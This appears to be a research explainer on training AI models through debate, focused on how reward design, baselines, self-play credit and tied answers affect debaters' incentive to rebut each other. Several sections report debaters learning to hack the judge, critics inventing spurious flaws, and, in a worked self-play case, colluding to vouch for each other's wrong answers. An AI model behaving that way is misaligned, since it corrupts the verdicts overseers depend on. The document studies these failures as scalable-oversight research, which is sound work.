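# How scoring only final answers removes debaters' incentive to engage, and the rewards designed to restore it

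## How debate is used to train a model

Debate is a method of training AI models in which two models argue about a question before a judge, whose verdict determines each model's reward. Researchers study it as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results humans cannot easily check. The arguments are meant to help the judge, who may recognise a mistake once a debater points it out, even if the judge could not have solved the problem or found the mistake alone. Whether debaters have a reason to point out mistakes depends on how the reward is computed, and researchers have tried several methods.

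### The 2018 proposal

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, which starts from a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to imitate. They cannot perform others, such as controlling a simulated robot to do a backflip, but can recognize success. For still other tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find. A system could be trained to point out these flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, so something has to respond to the criticism, and then to that response. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a claim that the judge can settle.

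Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can decide, rather than listing every consideration for and against each destination.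 A debater needs to defeat only one of its opponent's arguments to win.

The same paper models this mathematically by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*. A single model can convince *H* that a statement *q* is true if there is some evidence *x* that *H* accepts, or ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*). With an opponent, there must be an *x* that *H* still accepts after every possible reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Longer debates add more alternations of ∃ and ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. An equally fast judge checking unopposed evidence can settle only problems in the class NP. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy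 for what arguments could add to a weak judge's abilities.

For human judges and real models, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy). Neither agent has to lie, because the agents choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse, because the trainer has no prior definition of honesty and two agents that share a reward could collude on lies that are consistent with each other.

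Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier, saw only a few pixels, which the two players took turns revealing. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar chose the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The experimenters assigned one player to lie and used search to choose both players' moves, without training a debater. The result therefore bears on whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but not on whether a model would learn to play that way.

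In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected models to learn debate through self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides and improve against each other, as programs had done in Go and chess. Using the same weights for both debaters keeps them evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play also provides stronger opponents as the model improves, without anyone having to design them. Irving and colleagues had no proof that the process converges. They worried about a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first agent that lies again.

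### Two formats for the same question

A short example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A solver who forgets to subtract the overlap gets 53.

In a two-solution debate, which some papers call dual proposer debate, each model gives its own answer and shows its working. If one answers 47 and the other 53, for example, the first can point out that the second counted 15 twice, or it can ignore the other solution and repeat its own. The 2018 game uses this format, as does the version that Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where a human approves one of the answers and the system that produced it gets the reward. Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research,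 used a different payoff that let the judge declare both solutions right or both wrong. They and their co-author Goyal later abandoned the format, remarking in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on its final answer.

In a proposer-critic debate, only the proposer offers a solution. If the proposer answers 53, the critic checks the working and points out that the proposer has counted 15 twice, because it is a multiple of both 3 and 5. The judge then decides whether 53 is correct. Versions of the format differ in what the critic may do when the proposer gives the correct answer, 47. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree. In other versions, the critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the answer.

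### One training step

The most fully described recent training experiment is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used a proposer-critic format, and the problem about multiples can stand in for one of their problems.

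The model first receives the question with a prompt to act as the proposer, Alice. It reasons in a section hidden from the critic and the judge, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer, say 53. The same model then receives the question and the visible solution with a prompt to act as the critic, Bob, and writes a short critique. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times independently on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It is instructed to judge the answer regardless of what it thinks of the reasoning. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If two of the eight votes accept 53, Alice gets 0.25 and Bob gets 0.75. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and has the same incentives as a zero-sum game. The reward does not depend on the reference answer, 47.

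Reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights to make outputs with better rewards more likely, which requires several attempts to compare. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of the debate at random, generate everything before it once, and sample several responses at that turn. The debate continues from each response to its own verdict, but they train the model only on the responses at the chosen turn. When that turn is the critique, the model produces several critiques of the same solution, so differences in reward come from the critiques and from noise in the judge's votes, not from one solution being easier to attack than another. About half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout.

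In its simplest form, the adjustment for a response *y* to a context *x* is proportional to

(*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that response, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable attempts. A response that earned more than *b* becomes more likely and one that earned less becomes less likely.

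Each reward should be compared with the average for the same role. Suppose that the judge is lenient, so that solutions earn 0.75 on average and critiques 0.25. If five of the eight votes in one debate go to Alice, her solution earns 0.625, which is poor for a solution, and the critique earns 0.375, which is good for a critique. The average across both roles is 0.5, because the two rewards add up to 1. With that baseline, the update would encourage the weak solution and discourage the effective critique. With a separate baseline for each role, the solution scores −0.125 and the critique +0.125, so the update discourages the solution and encourages the critique.

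Self-play systems for games use the same remedy. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one shared model on both sides of zero-sum language games and keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game, because this reduces the variance of the updates more than a single global baseline does. *MARSHAL* (2025), which also trains language models through self-play, normalises rewards within each role, on the grounds that a baseline shared across roles can obscure what each player should learn.

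### Debate in training and debate at the time of answering

Many published experiments on debate, including both studies by the Palaestra group, use inference-time debate, which involves no training. The models argue with fixed weights, a judge reads the transcript, and the experimenter checks whether the verdict was right. These experiments can measure how good a reward signal debate would supply at the start of training, but not what happens after thousands of updates, when the debaters have had the chance to learn which arguments sway that particular judge. Elasky and Nakasako approximated a little of this training pressure by generating four candidate speeches and keeping the one with the highest score, though they note that choosing among speeches leaves the solutions unchanged.

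The word "debate" also covers techniques without a judge, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and settle it by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these from judge-mediated debate. The judge-free techniques aim to improve the answer to the question being discussed, and don't use the outcome to update any model's weights.

When debate is used as a training method, most of the transcript is needed only during training. Irving and colleagues had already noted that a trained system can stop once it has stated its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, say that at deployment they keep only the first response from Alice, the proposer. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that he may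 lie, provided that the pressure makes Alice's first answer correct. On this view, the goal is an accurate opening answer from the proposer, and bad critiques are a problem only insofar as they distort the proposer's reward.

That result is possible only if the model chooses its answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two options and told each debater which option to defend. A model that is assigned an answer cannot learn to pick better ones, so they measured whether training the debaters makes the judge more accurate.

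### Baselines and measures

Experimenters measure what an opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the judge can ask the consultant questions. Some studies assign the consultant its answer, which is sometimes false. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes the baseline artificially weak, since the consultant has to defend something it would not have said. They use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own solution. On the multiples problem, an open consultant that arrived at 53 would keep defending 53, and no opponent would be there to mention 15.

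In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with no opponent, the model writes one solution, the judge reads it, and the verdict is the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use this as their main comparison, with the same judge as in their debates. This is the ordinary way to train against a model judge, so debate would have to improve on it in practice. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an answer key, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Debate is unnecessary where a key exists, and the experimenters include RLVR as an approximate ceiling on performance.

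This literature measures both answer accuracy, the share of the proposer's final answers that match the reference answer, and judge accuracy, how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Reporting judge accuracy as a raw percentage can mislead. In one pairing tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge accepted every answer the consultant gave. Because 60.8% of those answers were correct, the judge scored 60.8% without telling right from wrong. The group therefore reports macro-F1, which computes F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) separately for correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. On this measure, the same judge scores 0.378. But macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, even when they are guessing, as a commenter on the group's post objected. The group responded by recomputing its comparisons with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that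 guesses at random.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it accepted, and FN the correct answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Their working definition of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, is a fall in this coefficient during training.

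Answer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. A critic that persuades the judge to reject correct solutions lowers judge accuracy, but the proposer may still learn to solve more problems, because its correct solutions can still win more often than its incorrect ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a training experiment in which accuracy on mathematics rose while the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

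## Why separate scoring leaves rebuttal unrewarded

In the June 2026 version of their post, Elasky and colleagues say they abandoned two-solution debate early on because debaters have no incentive to engage when the judge scores each only on its final answer. They make this point in one sentence, in a list of failures that is otherwise about datasets. They don't report how often their debaters addressed each other's arguments, and they had trained no debaters, so they could not have watched engagement decline. Their reasoning about incentives may well be right, but they offer no measurement to support it.

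Elasky and Nakasako had already tried the format in February, when they ran two-solution debates on coding problems and visual puzzles with GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-8B as the debaters. Each debater wrote a solution and then gave two speeches. Their planned next steps included competitive settings where debaters have assigned sides or an incentive to disagree, so they seem to have noticed early that their own setup gave debaters no such incentive. The critic in their later experiments has no solution of its own to restate, and Elasky and colleagues describe its contribution as a verification judgment instead of another attempt at the problem.

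Elasky and colleagues did not spell out the argument, so the notation, numbers and premises below are a reconstruction. Engagement means identifying and answering the specific claims in an opponent's argument rather than restating one's own case. It includes attacking the opponent's solution and replying to attacks on one's own, and a payoff can reward one without the other.

### What "judged only on the final answer" could mean

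Two debaters, A and B, each commit to a solution before the speeches begin. After reading both solutions and all the speeches, the judge accepts A's answer with probability *v*<sub>A</sub> and B's with probability *v*<sub>B</sub>. At least three payoffs fit the description "judged only on the final answer", and they give A very different incentives to speak.

Under answer-key scoring, A earns 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. No speech by either debater affects this. If the trainer samples several speeches that follow the same solution, they all earn the same reward, so none is better than the average and the update is zero. A model could learn to solve problems this way but would learn nothing about arguing. (A careless trainer might credit the whole transcript with the answer's reward. Speeches that happened to follow correct answers would then become more likely, whatever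 they contained.)

With separate verdicts, the judge reads everything, then accepts or rejects each answer independently of the other, so A earns *v*<sub>A</sub> and B earns *v*<sub>B</sub>. Speeches now matter, because A can raise *v*<sub>A</sub> by explaining its solution well or by answering an objection to it. But if A exposes a mistake in B's solution, that can only lower *v*<sub>B</sub>, which isn't part of A's reward, so A has no incentive to attack. This is probably what Elasky and colleagues had in mind, since the judge in their February experiments could rule for both debaters or for neither.

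A comparative payoff uses the same two verdicts but sets them against each other:

*R*<sub>A</sub> = (1 + *v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>) / 2  and  *R*<sub>B</sub> = (1 + *v*<sub>B</sub> − *v*<sub>A</sub>) / 2.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum reward. A now gains by lowering *v*<sub>B</sub>, even though the judge still considers only whether each answer is correct. The original game of Irving and colleagues has the same structure in a starker form, because its judge must name a single winner.

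*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines equivalent losses for a proposer and a responder who argue over *T* questions. The proposer gives a label *ŷ* for each question, and the judge returns a verdict *ỹ*. The proposer's loss *L*<sub>P</sub> is the number of questions on which the label and verdict differ, and the responder's loss is the number on which they agree, *T* − *L*<sub>P</sub>. Every verdict that helps one debater hurts the other by the same amount. The critic's reward of 1 − *r* in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues follows the same pattern, although the judge there rules only on the final answer.

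Taken literally, then, the sentence from the June post is too broad. A judge can look only at final answers and still give debaters a reason to attack each other. Separate scoring, in which a debater's reward depends only on the assessment of its own answer, removes that reason. Answer-key scoring and separate verdicts are both forms of separate scoring.

### A worked example

In the earlier counting problem, A gives the right answer, 47, and B gives 53. A rather trusting judge who reads both solutions and no criticism accepts A's answer with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.5. If A points out that B counted 15 twice, the judge checks, and B's probability, *v*<sub>B</sub>, falls to 0.2.

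With separate verdicts, A's reward is 0.9 whether or not it makes this point. If A makes it, B's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This improves B's training signal, because B's answer is wrong and the update should discourage it, but A gains nothing. Under the comparative payoff, making the point raises A's reward from (1 + 0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.70 to (1 + 0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85.

Now suppose A and B have written different programs for the same task, and both work. The judge accepts each with probability 0.9. A invents a flaw in B's program, the judge partly believes it, and *v*<sub>B</sub> falls to 0.7. With separate verdicts, A again gains nothing. Under the comparative payoff, A's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

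| Payoff | A's reward when it exposes B's real mistake | A's reward when it invents a flaw in B's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Separate verdicts | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Comparative | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

The comparative payoff gives A half of any reduction it causes in *v*<sub>B</sub>, so the truth of an attack matters only through its effect on the judge. In the example, the honest attack earns a higher payoff because it sways the judge more. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and critics in training runs have also learned to make spurious attacks.

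The theory of debate rules out such attacks by assumption. In Lechner and colleagues' setting, the judge is a fixed procedure, and the correct label always comes with a line of argument that no reply can defeat. If both players know the procedure and play optimally, the proposer always gives the true label and never loses. A judge whose confidence in a working program can drop from 0.9 to 0.7 because of an invented flaw does not fit that description. Lechner and colleagues also show that judging errors can multiply the mistakes of learners who don't know the procedure in advance. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k*.

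Separate verdicts don't reward debaters for inventing flaws, but only because they don't reward them for pointing out real ones either. If training removed every attack, two-solution debate would become two consultancies, with each model arguing only for its own answer. Elasky and Nakasako ran this arrangement as a baseline called dual consultancy. The concern behind the June remark is that rewarding debaters this way would turn debate into that baseline.

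### What the argument takes for granted

The example shows that A gains nothing by attacking, but concluding that A will not attack requires several more assumptions.

One assumption is that speeches cannot change the answers. This was true of the February experiments, where each debater wrote its solution before anyone spoke. If debaters could revise their answers, a debater rewarded for its final answer would have a reason to listen closely, because an opponent's objection might help it correct a mistake. Some training methods rely on this. *ReCrit* (2026), for instance, rewards a model for correcting its answer after a critique and penalises it for abandoning a correct one. But revision would not give anyone a reason to supply the objection. If A's criticism leads B to change 53 to 47, B gets the reward. Debaters who could revise would therefore have an incentive to listen to each other,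 but still none to attack each other's answers.

A shakier assumption is that the judge does not grade one answer against the other. The numbers in the counting problem depend on this assumption. Since 47 and 53 cannot both be right, a consistent judge's acceptance probabilities for them should add up to at most 1, but 0.9 and 0.5 add up to 1.4. Suppose instead that the judge treats evidence against one answer as evidence for the other, and starts at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. When A exposes the double counting, the judge moves to 0.85 and 0.15. A's reward under separate verdicts then rises by 0.25, even though the payoff formula has not changed.

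How much this matters depends on the task. Two different programs can both be correct, and in the February coding rounds both GPT-5-mini debaters were right 82% of the time, so a judge there has little reason to treat the programs as rivals. A visual puzzle with one correct grid is closer to the counting problem. Elasky and Nakasako give conflicting hints about how real judges reason. They suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters tends to compare them and conclude that one must be right. But they also mention preliminary data in which judges lean towards accepting both, and a judge with that habit would keep the verdicts separate.

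Having the judge compare answers does not solve the problem by itself. In a preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem from separate attempts, neither of which could criticise the other. The solution it preferred earned 1 and the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the ordinary setup with one solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. The result suggests that competition without rebuttal can push a model towards better presentation.

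The training algorithm can also introduce a comparison that the payoff lacks. Say the trainer pays A its own *v*<sub>A</sub>, but uses the average reward of the two debaters in that debate as the baseline. A's speech is then reinforced in proportion to

*v*<sub>A</sub> − (*v*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>)/2,

which rises from 0.20 to 0.35 when A exposes B's mistake. That is the same gain of 0.15 as under the comparative payoff. Scoring stays separate only if A's speech cannot move the baseline. *MADA-RL* (2026) describes a method that compares models without creating this loophole. A critic there writes its own answer after reading several others, and its training signal includes twice the difference between its own correctness and the average accuracy of the answers it read. The trainers compute that average before the critic writes anything, so the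 critic can do better than its peers but cannot gain by making them look worse.

With separate verdicts and none of these complications, an attack neither raises nor lowers A's reward, so training would leave A's habits roughly unchanged. Attacks disappear only if they use up something A could have used for its own case, as they do under a word limit. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. If A had 100 words and used 40 of them on B's double counting, it would have 40 fewer to explain why 47 is right. Suppose those words would have raised *v*<sub>A</sub> from 0.90 to 0.93. With separate verdicts, attacking would therefore lower A's reward by 0.03, and training would gradually remove the attack. Under the comparative payoff, the same 40 words would add 0.15 to A's reward as an attack and 0.015 as a defence.

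Attacking an opponent's solution can also defend one's own. By explaining that B counted 15 twice, A also shows why its own solution subtracts the six shared multiples, and a judge who had wondered about that step might be surer of 47. Separate verdicts still reward an attack that helps A's own case in this way. The incentive argument applies best to criticism that bears only on the opponent's solution, such as pointing out an arithmetic slip in a method A did not use.

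Finally, the argument depends on nobody attacking first, because separate verdicts do reward a debater for answering criticism of its own solution. If B claimed that A had missed some multiples of 3, and *v*<sub>A</sub> fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a good reply that brought it back to 0.85 would raise A's reward by 0.25. But B gains nothing by making the claim, so debaters trained to maximise reward would rarely attack each other, and there would be little to rebut.

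The order of speeches also limits rebuttal. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, both debaters spoke at the same time in each of two rounds, and neither saw the other's speech until the round ended. Attacks made in the second round therefore went unanswered, and a debater could reply in its second speech only if the opponent had attacked in the first.

Models that haven't been trained to debate may still attack each other's arguments, because a prompt tells them to or because their training data contains many human arguments. Elasky and Nakasako describe their debaters as answering each other's objections, even though the format did not reward raising them, so the debaters did engage at least to some degree. If the June remark is right, it is a prediction about how training would change this behaviour, and the prediction depends on attacks putting the attacker at some disadvantage.

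It is uncertain whether a prompt could keep debaters rebutting each other throughout training. Kenton and colleagues instructed one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and another to present the strongest evidence against the proposer. After training with a reward of 1 − *r*, the two behaved alike, and the instruction to confirm correct solutions no longer had any visible effect. That reward directly opposed the instruction, whereas separate verdicts would merely fail to reward rebuttal. The only pressure against rebutting would come from the words it uses up, so an instruction to rebut may not lose its effect in the same way.

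### When one model is paid for both sides

In self-play, the same model plays both debaters and receives both rewards. Whether it still matters that A gains nothing from B's loss depends on how the trainer assigns credit.

Debaters that share weights usually still receive separate rewards. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained one model on two episodes for every debate, one for each side. The judge chose between two answers, and the reward for each argument was the judge's logit (its raw score) for that side's answer minus its logit for the other. Kenton and colleagues also reward the two roles separately. The model therefore learns to help whichever side it is playing, and its incentives are the same as those of two separate models.

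Suppose the trainer instead treats the whole debate as one episode and credits the model with the sum of both rewards. With separate verdicts, the total in the counting problem is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 before A exposes B's mistake and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 afterwards, so the honest rebuttal reduces the model's reward by 0.3. Inventing a flaw in a working program lowers the total by only 0.2, from 1.8 to 1.6, so the useful attack is penalized more than the useless one. A previously had no incentive to either expose or hide B's mistake, but the combined reward gives it a reason to keep quiet, or even to vouch for 53. If both debaters are wrong, their best policy is to endorse each other, which is close to the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared from a shared reward.

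Comparative payoffs don't reward rebuttal when the trainer adds the two sides' payoffs together. The total is always 1, so no speech can change it, and the model learns nothing from the verdict. The same happens with Radhakrishnan's difference in logits, where the total is always zero. With an answer key, the total depends on the two solutions and not on the speeches, so rebuttal again goes unrewarded.

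The problem here comes from pooling the judge's approval. A team that shared an interest in correct answers would want its mistakes exposed. Lechner and colleagues study such a team, in which a proposer and a responder work together to minimise the number of wrong labels the proposer gives. The responder raises objections in good faith, "for the sake of the argument", so that the judge's verdict is informative. The researchers prove that for some problems opposed debaters cannot learn the right labels at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them after only a constant number of mistakes.

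This result shows what learners could achieve if they had that goal, but it doesn't provide a reward that would give them the goal. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, nobody reveals the true labels, so the debaters see only the judge's verdicts. A trainer in the same position can count verdicts but not correct answers. A trainer with an answer key could count correct answers, but would hardly need the debate.

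### Debaters that cannot engage

Models might also fail to engage because they lack the ability, whatever the reward. Radhakrishnan reports that in earlier attempts at debate at Anthropic, the models did not engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to argue over several rounds. He treats this failure as a limit on ability and does not say what reward those attempts used.

He responded by removing the need for engagement. Each debater wrote one opening statement, in which it could try to anticipate obvious objections, and never saw the other's. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, argued for assigned answers to questions about a passage hidden from the judge. The reward was comparative, so undermining the opponent's argument would have helped, but neither debater could see the argument it had to undermine. Training still made them more persuasive. With the judge trained alongside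 them, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A comparative reward favors anything that widens the gap between the two sides, and a debater can do that by strengthening its own case without addressing the opponent's.

A different kind of inability hampered a project at New York University. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the researchers wanted people with no programming experience to judge arguments about the output of code. They dropped the project in that form mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. The models were assigned their positions, so a lack of incentive to disagree does not explain the failure. Arguing for a falsehood is also a different skill from answering an opponent, so a model that does the first badly might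 still do the second adequately.

Changing the reward should change the same model's behavior if debaters lack the incentive to rebut, but it will do little until models improve if they can't rebut. For recent models, inability looks like the weaker explanation. The debaters in the February experiments answered objections without any training, and Kenton and colleagues found that their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Training may also have made the critic more skilled, but a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer would be expected to concede less often.

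Better debaters and a better payoff would not solve the problem of a judge that ignores criticism. If A's criticism leaves *v*<sub>B</sub> at 0.5, A earns nothing from it even under the comparative payoff. Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an answer key to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that directly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. In the February experiments, the judge did respond to the speeches. On the coding problems with GPT-5-mini, they changed 21% of its verdicts in two-solution debate, compared with 4.6% in dual consultancy.

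Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, which kept the best of four speeches, comes closest to testing the incentive argument in the two-solution format. It compared how much this selection helped the judge in debate and in consultancy, across eight combinations of task, model and format. Four of the differences were statistically significant, two in favour of debate and two against, and all four came from the proposer-critic format. The lack of significant differences in the two-solution format would make sense if selection did not reward attacks on the other solution, but it could also reflect a small effect or an unresponsive judge. The experiment also measured the accuracy of verdicts, not the content of the speeches. A direct test would train the same debaters once with separate verdicts and once with a comparative payoff, then count how often they addressed a specific claim in their opponent's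 solution under each.

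## When both debaters give the same answer

A comparative payoff rewards debaters for attacking each other only while their answers differ. Suppose that A and B both answer 47 in the counting problem. A judge who rates only the answers has to rate the two equally, so *v*<sub>A</sub> = *v*<sub>B</sub> and

*R*<sub>A</sub> = (1 + *v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>) / 2 = 1/2.

Nothing A says can change this. If A finds a slip in B's working and the judge loses confidence in 47, both ratings fall equally. If both debaters instead answer 53, A may realise during the debate that both solutions counted 15 twice, but admitting it also lowers both ratings equally, so A still earns one half.

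The rules of the 2018 game allow the two agents to give the same answer. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing", which lets the judge pick a winner even when the answers match. Debaters would then have a reason to criticise each other's working, but the reward would depend on who argued better, not on whether the shared answer was right.

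Open-ended tasks can have the same problem even when the debaters' answers differ. For example, two different programs may both work, so neither debater has an honest objection to the other's answer.

### How the incentive shrinks

Let *d* be the share of debates in which the answers differ, and *g* the average amount that A gains from honest rebuttal in those debates. A gains nothing in the others, so its expected gain per debate is

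*d* · *g* + (1 − *d*) · 0 = *d* · *g*.

Suppose each debater independently gives the right answer, 47, with probability *p*, which rises as debaters improve, and otherwise answers 53. Their answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In half of those debates A has the right answer, and exposing the double counting raises its reward by 0.15, as in the earlier example. In the other half A has the wrong answer and no honest objection to 47. So *g* is 0.075, and the expected gain is 0.15 · *p*(1 − *p*).

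| Chance that each debater is right | Answers differ | Both right | Both wrong | A's expected gain from honest rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.0375 |
| 0.70 | 42% | 49% | 9% | 0.0315 |
| 0.90 | 18% | 81% | 1% | 0.0135 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 98% | 0.01% | 0.0015 |

The gain is about 25 times smaller at 99% accuracy than at 50%. Below 50%, the gain rises with accuracy, because a model that is nearly always wrong in the same way also agrees with itself. If wrong answers vary, debaters disagree more often, and two mistaken debaters can expose each other's errors. But the answers can differ in at most 1 − *p*² of debates, which also approaches zero as the accuracy *p* approaches 1.

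Assuming independence overstates how often debaters disagree when both are copies of one model. For example, a model that solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time is right half the time overall. But its copies disagree in only 9.5% of debates, compared with 50% under independence. Half of the ties are on wrong answers, and these wrong ties fall mostly on the hard problems, where pointing out the mistake would have helped most.

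Ties on correct answers do less harm, since there is no mistake to expose and the trainer mainly wants the answer, but they give the model less practice at rebuttal. At 90% accuracy on the counting problem, a debater can learn something about how to argue from only 180 of every 1,000 debates, and at 99% from only about 20. Irving and colleagues worried that honest agents might forget how to expose lies, and frequent ties are one way that could happen.

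### The 2020 exchange about identical answers

The problem came up on the AI Alignment Forum, where abramdemski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* what instructions a judge should follow. Vanessa Kosoy proposed that the judge state the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that the first and second answers are correct. The first debater would receive *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> and the second *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>, which is the comparative payoff on a different scale. Kosoy expected both debaters to answer honestly in equilibrium.

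Abramdemski objected that "if both players give the same answer there is no training signal", so training could stall before the answers were any good. Kosoy replied that a tie only means a reward of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and that a learning algorithm can keep looking for answers that earn more. She conceded that debaters who give the same answer have no incentive to find flaws in it, so their debate may yield less feedback.

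Each was right about a different part of the debate. Suppose the opponent has answered 53, and the model being trained answers 53 in 95% of its attempts and 47 in the rest. An attempt that answers 53 earns 0.5. An attempt that answers 47 and then exposes the double counting earns 0.85, so training reinforces it. If the trainer samples eight attempts, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them answers 47. The model therefore does get a signal about which answer to give, as Kosoy said. But the speeches that follow a matching 53 all earn 0.5 however they are written, so the model learns nothing from them.

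The signal for answers also depends on a debater producing the better answer and winning with it. If 47 appeared in one attempt out of 200, only about 4% of groups of eight would contain it. In the same thread, abramdemski gave two more reasons the search might fail: most alternatives to the usual answer are worse, and a model may not yet be able to defend the right answer against attack. Training would then discourage variety, and the two copies would agree even more.

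Rohin Shah thought that ordinary machine-learning techniques could deal with this. If the answers match, the trainer can draw new ones or move on to another question, and if nearly all answers match, training is probably finished. The trainer could also use importance sampling, deliberately drawing different answers and correcting for how unlikely they were, or reward varied answers early in training and phase out that reward. abramdemski objected that skipping the question leaves the model with no training signal wherever it agrees with itself, and that copies of one network may agree long before they are right. But he accepted that some version of Shah's proposals would probably work.

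If the second debater must give a different answer from the first, it has to defend a worse one whenever the first has picked the best answer. A judge who knows this will favour the first debater whatever the arguments are, so the debaters have little reason to argue well. Vojta Kovařík suggested letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer, which could count as a draw. He thought this might lead to better equilibria, though he agreed that it gives a poor training signal.

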